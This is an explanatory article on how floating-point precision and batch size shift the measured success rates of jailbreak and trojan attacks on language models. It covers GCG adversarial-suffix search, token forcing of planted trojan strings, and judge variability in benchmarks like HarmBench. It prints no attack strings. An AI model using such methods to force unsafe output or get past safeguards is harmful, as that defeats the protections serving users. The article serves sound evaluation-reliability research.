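# How floating-point precision and batch size change the measured success of attacks on language models

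## How attacks on language models are run and scored

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, reported that their attacks on two language models succeeded 100% of the time on their own system. The attacks scored 97% and 98% on the competition's leaderboards.

The models and attack strings had stayed the same, and the team attributed the missing points to 16-bit arithmetic and a difference in batch size, the number of sequences a model processes together in one pass. An attack is an input designed to make a language model produce text it is not supposed to produce. That text may be instructions for a crime or, in this competition, one of a hundred malicious strings that the organisers had planted in the model (a "trojan"). Researchers run such attacks in bulk, which they call red teaming, and report the share that worked as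 the attack success rate. They use this rate to compare attack methods, rank models and judge whether a defence helps, so it is at least a nuisance when the rate varies by a few points from one machine to another.

### From logits to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard function called softmax turns the logits $\ell$ into probabilities:

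$$p(v \mid x_{1:n}) = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u}}$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is the text so far, $v$ is a candidate for the next token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A 150-token answer takes 150 rounds, and each token becomes part of the input to every later round.

Chat products usually draw the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. Lower temperatures make the most probable token more likely to be chosen. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding (or "argmax decoding" in some papers). This is also the most probable token, because softmax preserves order.

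Greedy decoding should give the same output on every run, because the weights and prompt are fixed and no token is drawn at random. Evaluations of attacks rely heavily on this. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) assumes that target models answer deterministically under greedy decoding for the sake of efficiency, since one run per prompt is then enough. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) sets the temperature to zero to make its results reproducible. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) calls greedy decoding the dominant setup in this line of research. It objects to the setup because real chatbots sample, not because greedy decoding might fail to repeat. A model that looks safe under greedy decoding may still produce harmful text a fair share of the time in use. Outside attack research, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari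 and Sindiramutty, 2026) lists regression tests and workflows in which one model grades another among the practices that assume determinism.

In practice, commercial services return varying answers even at temperature 0, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines. The essay reports the same for open-source serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang, which collect requests into batches and run the model on them, even when they run on a user's own hardware. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), greedy reruns reproduced only 12–58% of responses exactly, but just 1.0–4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed.

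### What an attack evaluation consists of

An evaluation starts from a list of behaviours, which are short descriptions of things the model should refuse to do, such as writing a phishing email. HarmBench has 510 of them and JailbreakBench has 100. An attack method turns each behaviour into one or more prompts. The target model generates a response to each prompt, up to a maximum length, and a judge marks the response as a success or a failure. The judge can be a crude rule that looks for refusal phrases, a classifier trained for the purpose, or another language model given written criteria.

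The attack success rate is then an average of the judge's verdicts. In a slightly extended version of the formula that Mazeika and colleagues use:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(f(x_i;\phi),\,y_i\big)$$

$N$ is the number of prompts, $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ is the behaviour it aims at, $f$ is the target model, and $J$ is the judge, which returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The added term $\phi$ is the configuration that the model runs in. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces $\phi$ and defines it to include the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text), the temperature, the decoding scheme, the maximum response length and any other governing settings. The paper does not name number format or batch size, but each belongs in $\phi$ if it can change a response.

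The formula also gives the smallest possible change in the rate. With one prompt for each of JailbreakBench's 100 behaviours, changing one verdict moves the rate by one percentage point.

Everything in the formula affects the score, so the score describes the whole pipeline, not just the prompt. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed how much the judge can change it. They ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 requests each. One attack translates the request into a language that is rare in training data. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under a judge that only checks for refusal phrases, but in 4 of 150 (2.7%) under a language model with stricter written criteria. Part of the reason is that 31 of 50 responses from one model only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor anything harmful.

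Judges also differ in how often they agree with people. For JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 jailbreak prompts with their responses, took the majority vote as the correct label, and added 100 harmless examples from an existing test set. They then ran six automatic judges on all 300. The phrase-matching rule gave the correct label 56.0% of the time, and the best judge, Meta's Llama-3-70B model with a custom prompt, 90.7%. A judge that is itself a language model runs on a GPU (the parallel processor that does the arithmetic), as the target does, so its verdicts can vary for the same numerical reasons. Chao and colleagues preferred an open model partly because GPT-4 was known to give varying verdicts even with a fixed random seed.

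Attempts matter as well. Many papers count a behaviour as broken if any of $K$ responses passes the judge. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 1% for a single attempt and about 60% for 90 attempts, although the attack is no better. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum response length alone could also change the success rate by up to 30% under the phrase-matching judges of earlier work, so they fixed it at 512 tokens. JailbreakBench uses 150 by default.

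Small implementation choices can also change an attack's measured success rate, and they are harder to spot. Beyer and colleagues ran the same attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, in several setups that a careful researcher might plausibly use. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they left out the system message. One variant stored the model in an 8-bit integer format instead of BF16, a 16-bit format. They attribute a 14-point drop in success rate to the 8-bit model, but that comparison also changes the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's turn begins and ends. The drop is only 6 points, from 77% to 71%, when the 8-bit run is compared with the run that uses the same template and the same filter for unusable tokens. This result shows that number format can be one of the ordinary sources of variation, but it doesn't estimate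 the effect of switching between 16-bit setups, because an 8-bit model is a coarser approximation than anything in the competition.

Two or three points from rounding look minor next to a gap of 93 points between two judges, but they are harder to account for. Researchers choose the judge, the number of attempts and the response length, so they can report them, but the batch size, which can affect rounding, is often set by the serving software.

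### Searching for an attack string

People write some attacks by hand and find others by automatic search. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG adds a string of tokens to the user's request and keeps changing that string until the model begins its answer with a chosen phrase agreeing to the request. The reasoning is that a model that has started to comply will probably continue.

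The search needs a number to improve. GCG uses the negative log-probability of the target text $t_1,\dots,t_H$ after the prompt $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p(t_i \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

A low loss means that the model gives the target text a high probability. At each step, the method uses the model's gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to a small change in each token, to find promising single-token replacements. It tries a few hundred of the resulting strings, computes the exact loss of each, and repeats the process with the best one. Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights, so the search runs on open models. Zou and colleagues found that some of the strings also worked on commercial models.

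At the default settings, the search scores 512 candidates per step for 500 steps, which Beyer and colleagues count as 256,000 passes through the model for one attack string. GCG papers also call the 512 a "batch size", which can mislead because the GPU may process all 512 candidates at once or, if memory is short, in several smaller groups. Either way, the search typically scores a string alongside many others, while the final test may run the same string alone.

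Straznickas and colleagues use the term "token forcing" for finding a prompt that makes a model output a fixed sequence of tokens. In the trojan part of the competition, this was the whole task, and an attack succeeded if the model produced the planted string under greedy decoding. In the red-teaming part, which targeted a version of Meta's Llama-2 with safety training, forcing an agreeable opening was only an unreliable proxy for the real goal. The model opened with the forced words and then refused mid-answer more often than the team expected.

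When scoring requires an exact string, one wrong token counts as a failure, whereas a judge of harmful content can accept many different wordings. For Vicuna, an open chat model, Zou and colleagues reported exact matches for 88 of 100 target strings and success on 99 of 100 harmful behaviours.

The search also uses a different criterion from the test. The search looks for a string that raises the sum of the target tokens' log-probabilities, while the test checks whether each target token has the highest logit at its position. A string can do well on the sum even when one target token's logit is only slightly higher than the next-highest logit at that position.

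### Why models run in 16 bits and in batches

A computer stores each of a model's weights in a fixed number of bits. The 32-bit floating-point format, FP32, takes four bytes per number, and the two common half-precision formats, FP16 and BF16, take two. The weights of Llama-2-13B, the larger of the red-teaming targets, take up about 52 GB in FP32 and 26 GB in half precision. Straznickas and colleagues timed their attacks on an Nvidia A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory, which could hold only the 16-bit version. Researchers also use half precision for speed. According to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, an FP32 run takes roughly twice the memory and twice the computing of a 16-bit run. Half precision is less exact, because fewer bits leave larger gaps between neighbouring numbers.

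Batching also increases speed. A GPU runs many cores at once, and a simple way to keep them busy is to give each core its own sequence or its own piece of the output. With a small batch, there may be fewer pieces than cores, which leaves some cores idle. In the competition's smaller red-teaming track, the organisers capped computing at 48 hours on an A100 for 2,500 attack prompts, or about 69 seconds each, which gave entrants a strong reason to process strings in batches.

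On a shared server, batch size depends on traffic. The serving engine groups whatever requests arrive together, and users cannot see how many other requests are processed with theirs. Thinking Machines identifies this varying load as the main reason nearly all such services give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0.

A local run and a leaderboard run can differ in several ways even when the weights and the prompt are the same. On CodaLab, the site that hosted the trojan track, participants submitted their predictions, and the system scored them against trojans held back from the training set. The organisers had to run the model again on their own equipment to check whether a submitted string still made it produce the target. They may have used a different type of GPU or a different software version, and Thinking Machines note that either can change the result of the same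 matrix multiplication. The batch size can also differ, as it did here, and in some evaluations so does the number format.

The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge seem to have expected this to matter little. The challenge's *Starter Kit for TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* offered a local evaluation for use after the competition and described its scores as comparable with the official ones. That is fair for most purposes, since scores of 97% and 100% indicate similar levels of vulnerability, but less so when two teams near the top of a ranking are a point apart.

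In JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues regarded GPU arithmetic as a usually negligible source of randomness for models run locally. When they queried some of the same models through Together AI, a hosting company, the success rate differed from the local one by at most 1–3%. This figure combines any effect of batch size with the effects of anything else the company might do differently. They accept both local and hosted runs on their leaderboard, state a preference for local ones, and record the date and type of inference for each submission.

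## How half precision and batch size change the computation

Batch size can change a model's answer to a prompt, even though each sequence goes through the same multiplications and additions whether the GPU processes it alone or with others. The GPU rounds the result of almost every addition, so the sum depends on the order in which it adds the terms. Batch size can change that order, and the number format determines how coarse the rounding is.

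### Number formats

A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. One bit holds the sign $s$, a group of exponent bits gives the scale $e$, and the fraction bits hold the digits $f$ after the leading 1:

$$(-1)^s \times 1.f \times 2^{e}$$

A floating-point format's exponent bits determine its range, and its fraction bits determine how closely spaced its numbers are. BF16 has the same eight exponent bits as FP32, so it covers nearly the same range, but it has only seven fraction bits. FP16 has ten fraction bits but a much smaller range, and its largest number is 65,504.

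| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Machine epsilon | Gap between neighbouring numbers near 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | $2^{-23}$ ≈ 0.00000012 | about 0.000002 |
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | $2^{-10}$ ≈ 0.00098 | about 0.016 |
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | $2^{-7}$ ≈ 0.0078 | 0.125 |

Machine epsilon is the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the format. The gap doubles at each power of two, so between 16 and 32 it is 16 times machine epsilon. BF16 can represent 20 and 20.125 but nothing in between, so two tokens with exact logits of 20.01 and 20.05 would both round to 20 and tie. FP16 would round them to different values.

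### Adding in a different order

Computers normally round a result to the nearest number that the format can hold. In FP16, the gap between neighbouring numbers from 2,048 to 4,096 is 2, so 2,049 does not exist. It lies exactly halfway between 2,048 and 2,050, and the standard rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last fraction bit is 0, which here is 2,048. Adding two ones to 2,048 therefore gives different totals:

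$$(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048 + 1 = 2048$$

$$2048 + (1 + 1) = 2048 + 2 = 2050$$

Each 1 is too small to change the total when added on its own, but the 1s are just large enough to change it if they are added together first. Floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms can change the result, although $a + b$ and $b + a$ are still equal.

The order of addition can change a sum even when the numbers are small. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is slightly more than half the gap between 1 and the next BF16 number, so the total rounds up to about 1.0078. If the computer starts from 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each sum rounds back to 1. In FP32 these two orders give identical bits, but in another of the paper's examples, the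 order of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 changes the last bits of the sum in both formats.

A sum with more terms has more possible results. Thinking Machines took four positive and four negative numbers that cancel to exactly zero and added them in 10,000 random orders. They got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

### Rounding at the end of a sum

The FP16 sum above loses more precision than the sums in most GPU kernels. Matrix multiplications in half precision usually run on tensor cores, GPU units that multiply small blocks of numbers and add up the products. According to *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025), tensor cores take FP16 inputs, keep each product at full precision and accumulate the products in FP32. Nvidia's programming guide, quoted in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* (2024), guarantees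 at least single precision (FP32) for the running total when the output is FP32, but only half precision when both the running total and the output are FP16. In the tests of *Dissecting Tensor Cores via Microbenchmarks* (2022), the hardware computed at higher precision even in the second case and converted only the final result to FP16.

A typical kernel adds in FP32 and rounds the finished sum to 16 bits when writing it to memory. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a program that imitates GPU arithmetic on an ordinary processor, including this final rounding to BF16. The program matched, to the last bit, every intermediate value that four types of Nvidia GPU computed for the feed-forward part of one of Alibaba's open Qwen models.

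FP32 accumulation makes the differences between orders of addition much smaller, but rounding the final sum to BF16 can enlarge them again. Suppose one order gives 20.062498 and another gives 20.062502. The nearest BF16 values are 20 and 20.125, with a midpoint of 20.0625. The first sum therefore rounds down and the second rounds up, which turns a difference of 0.000004 into one of 0.125.

Usually both sums lie on the same side of a midpoint and round to the same BF16 number. If two FP32 sums differ by two of FP32's steps, and sums fall evenly between midpoints, a BF16 midpoint separates them about once in 32,768 cases. But a model rounds many times for each token. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model represents each token as 4,096 numbers and passes them through 32 layers. Even one rounding per number per layer makes 131,072 roundings per token, so about four numbers would move by a full BF16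 step. This is a rough estimate, since real sums can differ by more or less than two steps, but it shows why rounding at the end doesn't remove all the differences, and every later layer then starts from slightly different inputs.

A rounding midpoint falls between the two sums eight times as often in FP16 as in BF16, but each time the rounded results differ by only an eighth as much.

### How batch size changes the order

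A reduction, such as a sum, turns many numbers into one. In a language model, RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention rely on reductions. The rest of the model mostly handles each number separately, so it has no sum to reorder.

The GPU can compute each sum on a single core or divide it among several. Kernels tend to divide the sums when the batch is small, because some cores would otherwise be idle.

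*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with a GPU that has two cores and a row of four numbers, $a, b, c, d$. If the row is alone in its batch, the kernel splits it between the cores. One core computes $a+b$, the other computes $c+d$, and the kernel adds the results to get $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If the batch holds four rows, each core takes whole rows and adds each one from left to right, as $((a+b)+c)+d$, without using values from the other rows. If the row is 2048, 0, 1, 1 and the sums are in FP16, the batch of one would give 2050 and the batch of four would give 2048.

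**RMSNorm** rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, so that the numbers keep a similar overall size from layer to layer. It adds up the squares of the numbers to find their mean, then divides each number by the square root of that mean. As Thinking Machines explain, a kernel with at least as many tokens as cores can give each core a complete list. Making the batch larger doesn't change the order of addition, because each core processes more lists one after another. Making it smaller eventually leaves cores idle, and a kernel that then splits each list among several cores adds the squares in a different order.

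**Matrix multiplication** accounts for most of a model's computing. Every number in the output is a sum of products, often with thousands of terms. The usual kernel divides the output into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to one core, which computes all the sums in it. In an example from Thinking Machines, an output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers is divided into tiles of 128 by 128. The resulting 64 tiles occupy 64 cores, but an Nvidia A100 has 108 cores and an H100 has 132. To use the remaining cores, a kernel can also split the sums themselves and add the partial totals at the end. This technique is called "split-K", where K is the number of terms in each sum.

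Batch size can also change which tensor-core instruction the kernel uses, and each instruction has its own fixed way of adding several products. According to Cankaya, one BF16 instruction on the A100 splits 16 products into two groups of eight and adds each group to the running total. *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (2025) found the same group size for FP16 and BF16 on two consumer GPUs. An instruction built for a large tile wastes most of its work on a small batch, so kernels for small batches may use a smaller instruction that adds products in a different order. Thinking Machines notes that the fastest kernels at batch size 1 usually don't use tensor cores.

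In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe how such kernels split one sum among 32 threads. Each thread adds up pieces taken at regular intervals along the row, and the threads then combine their totals in pairs until one number remains. This order is very different from that of a single core adding the row from start to end. The paper also shows that changing the size of the output tiles is harmless as long as the instruction and the cuts within the sum stay the same, because it only moves work between threads and leaves the order of each sum unchanged.

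Users often can't look up the order in which a kernel adds terms. PyTorch, the software framework behind most of this research, commonly uses Nvidia's cuBLAS library for matrix multiplications. cuBLAS selects a kernel based on the dimensions of the matrices, one of which grows with the batch, and Nvidia does not publish the rules. Yang and colleagues worked out the order from rounding errors. They filled a row of 576 terms with zeros, except for 1,024, −1,024 and a number so tiny that adding it to 1,024 in FP32 leaves 1,024. The correct total is the tiny number. If all three values fall in the same part of the sum and the tiny one comes first, it is lost to rounding and the total is zero. If the two large values cancel in another part, the total is correct. By moving the large pair along the row, they found that cuBLAS had split the sum into three parts of 192 terms. Kernels that they rebuilt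 from such tests matched cuBLAS bit for bit on three types of Nvidia GPU, except where a bug affects the library's result.

**Attention** compares each token with the earlier tokens and takes a weighted average of the information stored for them. This means summing over the earlier tokens, and there may be thousands of them. The serving engine keeps the stored information in the key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to recompute it for every new token.

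During generation, each sequence adds only one token per step. Unless the batch is large, this gives the GPU too few separate sums, so kernels split the KV cache across cores. For example, four cores might each take 250 entries from a cache of 1,000. The number of parts often depends on how many cores the rest of the batch occupies.

Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, found this dependence in the code of a kernel that calculates the number of parts directly from the batch size. If the requests have long enough caches, it uses nine parts for a batch of 8 and three for a batch of 32. The kernel comes from a collection written by AI agents, and Bao and colleagues confirmed that batch size or composition could change the result in 19 of the 83 kernels to which the question applied. That share is weak evidence about vLLM or cuBLAS, whose kernels mostly have human authors,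 but the mechanism is the same.

In attention, the computation can also depend on how the engine divides up the text of a single request. Many engines save work by reusing the KV cache for an opening that several prompts share. Thinking Machines give the example of 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones, with a kernel that works in blocks of 32. Handling the cached and new tokens separately takes three blocks plus two, while handling all 128 together takes four, so the sums are grouped differently. This could matter in attack evaluations, where every prompt may begin with the same system message.

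### Three kinds of repeatability

A claim that a model is "deterministic" can mean several things, depending on what is allowed to change between two runs.

Run-to-run determinism is the weakest guarantee. It requires identical bits only when the whole computation is the same, including the machine, the software and the batch. *CertiSum* (2026) points out that the kernel only needs to add numbers in a repeatable order. That order needn't be the most accurate, and another kernel with a different repeatable order can give a different result.

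Batch invariance also allows the batch to change. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, $F_n$ is a kernel working on a batch of $n$ sequences, and $X$ and $X'$ are two batches. The kernel is batch-invariant if

$$x_i = x'_j \;\Rightarrow\; F_n(X)_i = F_m(X')_j$$

for all batch sizes $n$ and $m$ and all positions $i$ and $j$. In words, the same sequence always gets the same result, whatever accompanies it. Many common kernels lack this property but do have position invariance, which means that moving a sequence to another place in a batch of the same size changes nothing. Zhao and colleagues put the standard kernels for RMSNorm and matrix multiplication in this group. An attention kernel that leaves the KV cache whole has both properties, and one that splits it has neither. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, reached the same classification for RMSNorm and for matrix multiplication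 with cuBLAS.

Cankaya tested the effect of batch size by keeping one sequence fixed and adding others to its batch. Adding sequences generally changed the results for the fixed one, but the wording of the added sequences made no difference. Some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, occasionally gave identical results. While the model was reading the prompt, the differences between batch sizes disappeared once the prompt exceeded about 4,000 tokens, apparently because the software used the same kernels for all of them. A typical GCG prompt, with one request and a short string of added tokens, is far shorter than that. While the model was generating the answer, identical results were rarer with longer texts.

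Invariance across hardware and software means getting the same bits on different equipment. Ordinary systems don't provide it, and the problem predates chatbots. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme ran image-recognition networks on 75 combinations of processor and memory in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*. The same trained network and input could produce up to 26 different sets of output probabilities, although the predicted label rarely changed.

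Part of the reason is the hardware. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) records how many products the tensor cores of eleven GPUs add at once, how many bits they keep and how they round. Software can't change these properties, and Nvidia's documentation for tensor-core instructions describes the order of accumulation and the rounding as "unspecified". But Cankaya rented GPUs of the same type, A100s, from two companies and got identical results from both. A minor update of Nvidia's CUDA software, from version 12.8 to 12.9, also made no difference on the A100, though the values inside a Qwen model differed by 1–5% between versions 11.8 and 12.1.

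Cankaya also ranked these influences roughly by the size of their effects. Number format had the largest effect, followed by attention software and then GPU type. Batch size was among the influences with the smallest effects. The ranking measures changes in the numbers inside the model, and even a small change can alter an answer if two candidate tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

### The dispute over thread timing

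A common explanation for why a model's answers vary at temperature 0 is the GPU's parallelism. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and small timing differences determine which finishes first. If the GPU adds the threads' results in the order they arrive, the sum can change each time, even when nothing else does. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, writing that the order of a reduction is "determined by thread scheduling".

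An instruction called an atomic add lets many threads add to the same total without overwriting one another, but it doesn't fix the order in which they add. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues compared six ways of summing a long list of numbers on a GPU in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*. Only the two methods that relied on atomic adds for the total were not repeatable. The team used one of these methods to sum each of 100 lists of a million random numbers 10,000 times. The results varied even in a 64-bit format, which is far more precise than any format used in a typical language model.

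Thinking Machines reply that this explanation is mostly wrong for language models, because the forward pass (the computation that turns a prompt into logits) normally contains no atomic adds. When a kernel has enough rows, each core can compute whole sums by itself, so the cores don't need to add to a shared total. A kernel that does split its sums can store the partial results and add them in a fixed order at the end, so the order of addition doesn't depend on when each thread finishes. Using a fixed order needn't be slow. In the timings of Shanmugavelu and colleagues, the method that used atomic adds for every number took about a hundred times as long as the fastest alternatives.

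Thinking Machines support their argument with two short tests. In one, they multiplied two random 2,048 by 2,048 matrices in BF16 on a GPU, then repeated the multiplication 1,000 times. Every repetition matched the original result exactly. If thread timing affected the order of addition in this kernel, some bits should have changed.

The other test varied the batch size. The script multiplied a single row of 4,096 numbers by a large matrix, then multiplied a batch of 2,048 rows that included the same row by the same matrix. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669.25. Running the script again gave the same difference, so the calculation was repeatable but not batch-invariant.

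The size of that difference is a poor guide to the differences in real models. The test uses inputs from −1,000 to 1,000, arranged so that huge positive and negative products nearly cancel. Added from one end of the row to the other, the products reach a running total of about a billion before it falls back to within two million of zero. The script doesn't set a number format, so PyTorch uses FP32, whose numbers are 64 apart near a billion. A difference of 1,669 is only about 26 of these gaps. Sums in a language model involve much smaller values and less extreme cancellation. The test does show that changing the batch size alone can alter a row, even in FP32.

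Thinking Machines concludes from these results that the answers change because server load varies. By their account, a server that received exactly the same requests at the same times would give the same answers. When the team replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, 1,000 greedy answers that had varied became identical, which is hard to explain if thread timing is the main cause.

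Cankaya's measurements support the same conclusion. Unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, another common library for running models, repeated their results bit for bit when the GPU type, software, number format, batch size and division of work between GPUs were fixed. Yuan and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because they compared runs with different batch sizes, GPU types and numbers of GPUs, and such runs can differ under both explanations.

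The cause of the variation matters when researchers check an attack by running it again. If thread timing were the cause, a few repeats on the same machine would reveal that the result is unstable. If batch size is the cause, an attack string can succeed every time it is run in a particular batch of 64 and fail every time it is run alone, so repeating the same configuration doesn't show whether the attack works in another.

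Thinking Machines acknowledges that its assumption that all matrix multiplications are repeatable is "not totally true", though it holds for most common kernels. Cankaya found an exception in vLLM. A Qwen model with weights compressed to integers gave identical results on repeated runs when one of the engine's optional kernels was switched on, but different results when it was off, because the replacement kernel used atomic adds. Researchers who compress a model to fit it on a small GPU may therefore get results that vary with thread timing.

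Timing can also affect the output before the calculation starts. Some software times several kernels and keeps the fastest, so small fluctuations in speed can change which kernel it uses. Schlögl and colleagues ran one image network 33 times on the same GPU, each time in a new session, and got four different outputs because the software had selected different algorithms. They used an older version of TensorFlow and a type of network that chatbots don't use. But PyTorch's compiler can also select kernels by speed, and Yang and colleagues warn that two versions of the same kernel may not produce bit-identical results.

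When a large model runs on several GPUs, they have to combine their partial sums, a step that Thinking Machines leave out of their discussion. Zhao and colleagues classify one common method, in which the GPUs pass their results around a ring, as neither batch-invariant nor position-invariant. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. *DiFR* (2025) notes that these subnetworks may have limited capacity, so the other sequences in a batch can affect which ones a token uses. The content of another user's request could then change the answer by more than a rounding error. Neither complication applies to the Llama-2 models in the Trojan Detection Challenge, which have no such subnetworks and fit on one GPU in half precision.

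## How a rounding difference becomes a different response

Under greedy decoding, a rounding difference changes the text only if it changes which token has the highest logit. Most rounding differences are far too small to do that. But a response has hundreds of tokens, and changing one can change everything after it.

### The top-two margin

Call the highest logit at some position $\ell_a$ and the second-highest $\ell_b$. The top-two margin is the difference between them:

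$$m = \ell_a - \ell_b$$

Now run the same model with another batch size or number format, so that the two logits change by $\varepsilon_a$ and $\varepsilon_b$. The runner-up overtakes the leader if

$$\varepsilon_b - \varepsilon_a > m$$

For the second-ranked token to overtake the top-ranked one, rounding error must raise its logit relative to the top token's by more than the margin between them. An error that raises both logits equally doesn't change their order. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state the condition for every token in the vocabulary, because a third-ranked token can also win if its logit rises enough. If no logit changes by more than 0.1, the top-ranked token stays the same at every position where the margin is above 0.2.

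The margin also gives the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, since the denominators in softmax cancel:

$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} = e^{m}$$

The most likely token is about 500 times as probable as the runner-up when their logits differ by 6.25, but only 13% more probable when they differ by 0.125.

Yuan and colleagues give an example of such a near-tie, in which two BF16 runs of the same model chose different tokens. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the run continued with "have". The first run's probabilities imply that the logit for "know" was 0.125 higher than the logit for "have", which is exactly one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32. The other candidates kept almost the same probabilities relative to "have" in both runs, so the numbers are consistent with a single rounding step in the logit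 for "know" erasing its lead.

Near-ties like this are uncommon. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on Wikipedia passages, processing each passage alone and then in a batch of 32, and compared the model's top token at 32,640 positions. In FP16, the top token changed at 62 positions, all with a margin below 0.05. Only 4.3% of all positions had a margin that small, and about 96% of those kept the same top token. Processing each passage alone a second time changed nothing, so batching caused the differences.

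They also compared number formats on a single type of GPU:

| Format | Typical change in the margin | Change exceeded at 1 position in 1,000 | Positions with a different top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.084 | 0.375 | 320 |
| FP16 | 0.011 | 0.047 | 45 |
| FP32 | 0.000012 | 0.000055 | 0 |

Changes in the margins are about eight times as large in BF16 as in FP16, as expected because BF16 has three fewer fraction bits. In both formats, about half of the margins didn't change because the underlying error was too small to affect the rounded result.

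Margins tend to be wider when a chat model answers a question than when a model predicts text written by someone else. After training on school maths problems, the chat version of the same Qwen model had a median margin of 6.25 in its answers, and only 5% of positions had a margin below 0.375. In BF16, batching changed the top token at margins of up to 0.5, but half of the changes occurred at 0.125 or less.

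The margin between the top two logits is a better guide to these changes than the size of the error inside the model. Du and colleagues compared BF16 and FP16 runs of TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 100 maths problems. The answers differed on 59. At the first different token, the top two tokens had equal BF16 logits in 30 of these, so the median margin was 0. At comparable positions in the answers that agreed, the median was 5.9. The numbers inside the model differed between the two formats by about the same amount in both groups, though slightly less in the answers that diverged.

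*Vega-Fafnir* (2026) reports a similar pattern for speculative decoding, in which the model checks several guessed tokens in one pass. This also changes the shape of the computation. Across 18,689 positions, the largest margin at which two outputs first diverged was 0.375. In about 99% of comparisons between a position where the token changed and one where it didn't, the changed position had the smaller margin. A position's distance into the text did not help predict a change.

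### One changed token changes the rest

Each token the model generates becomes part of its input, so once two runs have chosen different tokens, their next logits can differ by far more than any rounding error. For example, the words likely to follow "I know" differ from those likely to follow "I have". Even if the runs later produce the same words for a while, the earlier difference stays in the context and can make them diverge again.

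A difference as small as the last bit of one logit could make two answers diverge. In the TinyLlama experiment, 24 of the 59 diverging pairs also differed in length. The mean difference was 34 tokens and the largest was 236, with answers capped at 256 tokens.

The chance of divergence also grows with the length of the answer. If each token independently has a chance $q$ of changing, the formula for repeated attack attempts also gives the chance that at least one of $n$ tokens changes:

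$$1-(1-q)^n$$

For example, if $q$ is 0.05%, or one token in 2,000, this gives about 7% for JailbreakBench's default 150-token responses and about 23% for HarmBench's 512 tokens.

Measured per-token rates are often higher. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty cite *MarginGate* (2026) for rates of 0.3–1.3% across five models. At 0.3%, the formula gives a 36% chance that a 150-token response changes somewhere, and a 79% chance for a 512-token response. At 1.3%, nearly every 512-token response would change.

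The chance that a token changes is practically zero where the margin is wide and high where two tokens are tied. Some prompts lead to answers with many near-ties and others to answers with none. If the changes are concentrated in a few prompts, fewer responses diverge than the formula, which assumes independence, predicts from the average rate.

A fixed configuration normally repeats the same rounding errors exactly. A 23% chance of divergence therefore means that 23% of prompts would get different answers under two configurations, not that the answer to one prompt would change in 23% of repeated runs.

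The errors disappear for some input shapes. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed more than half of the margins when passages were 256 tokens long, but none when they were 512. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed margins but a batch of 32 did not. These lengths are specific to one model, GPU and software library, but a researcher who tested only 512-token passages would have concluded that batch size didn't matter.

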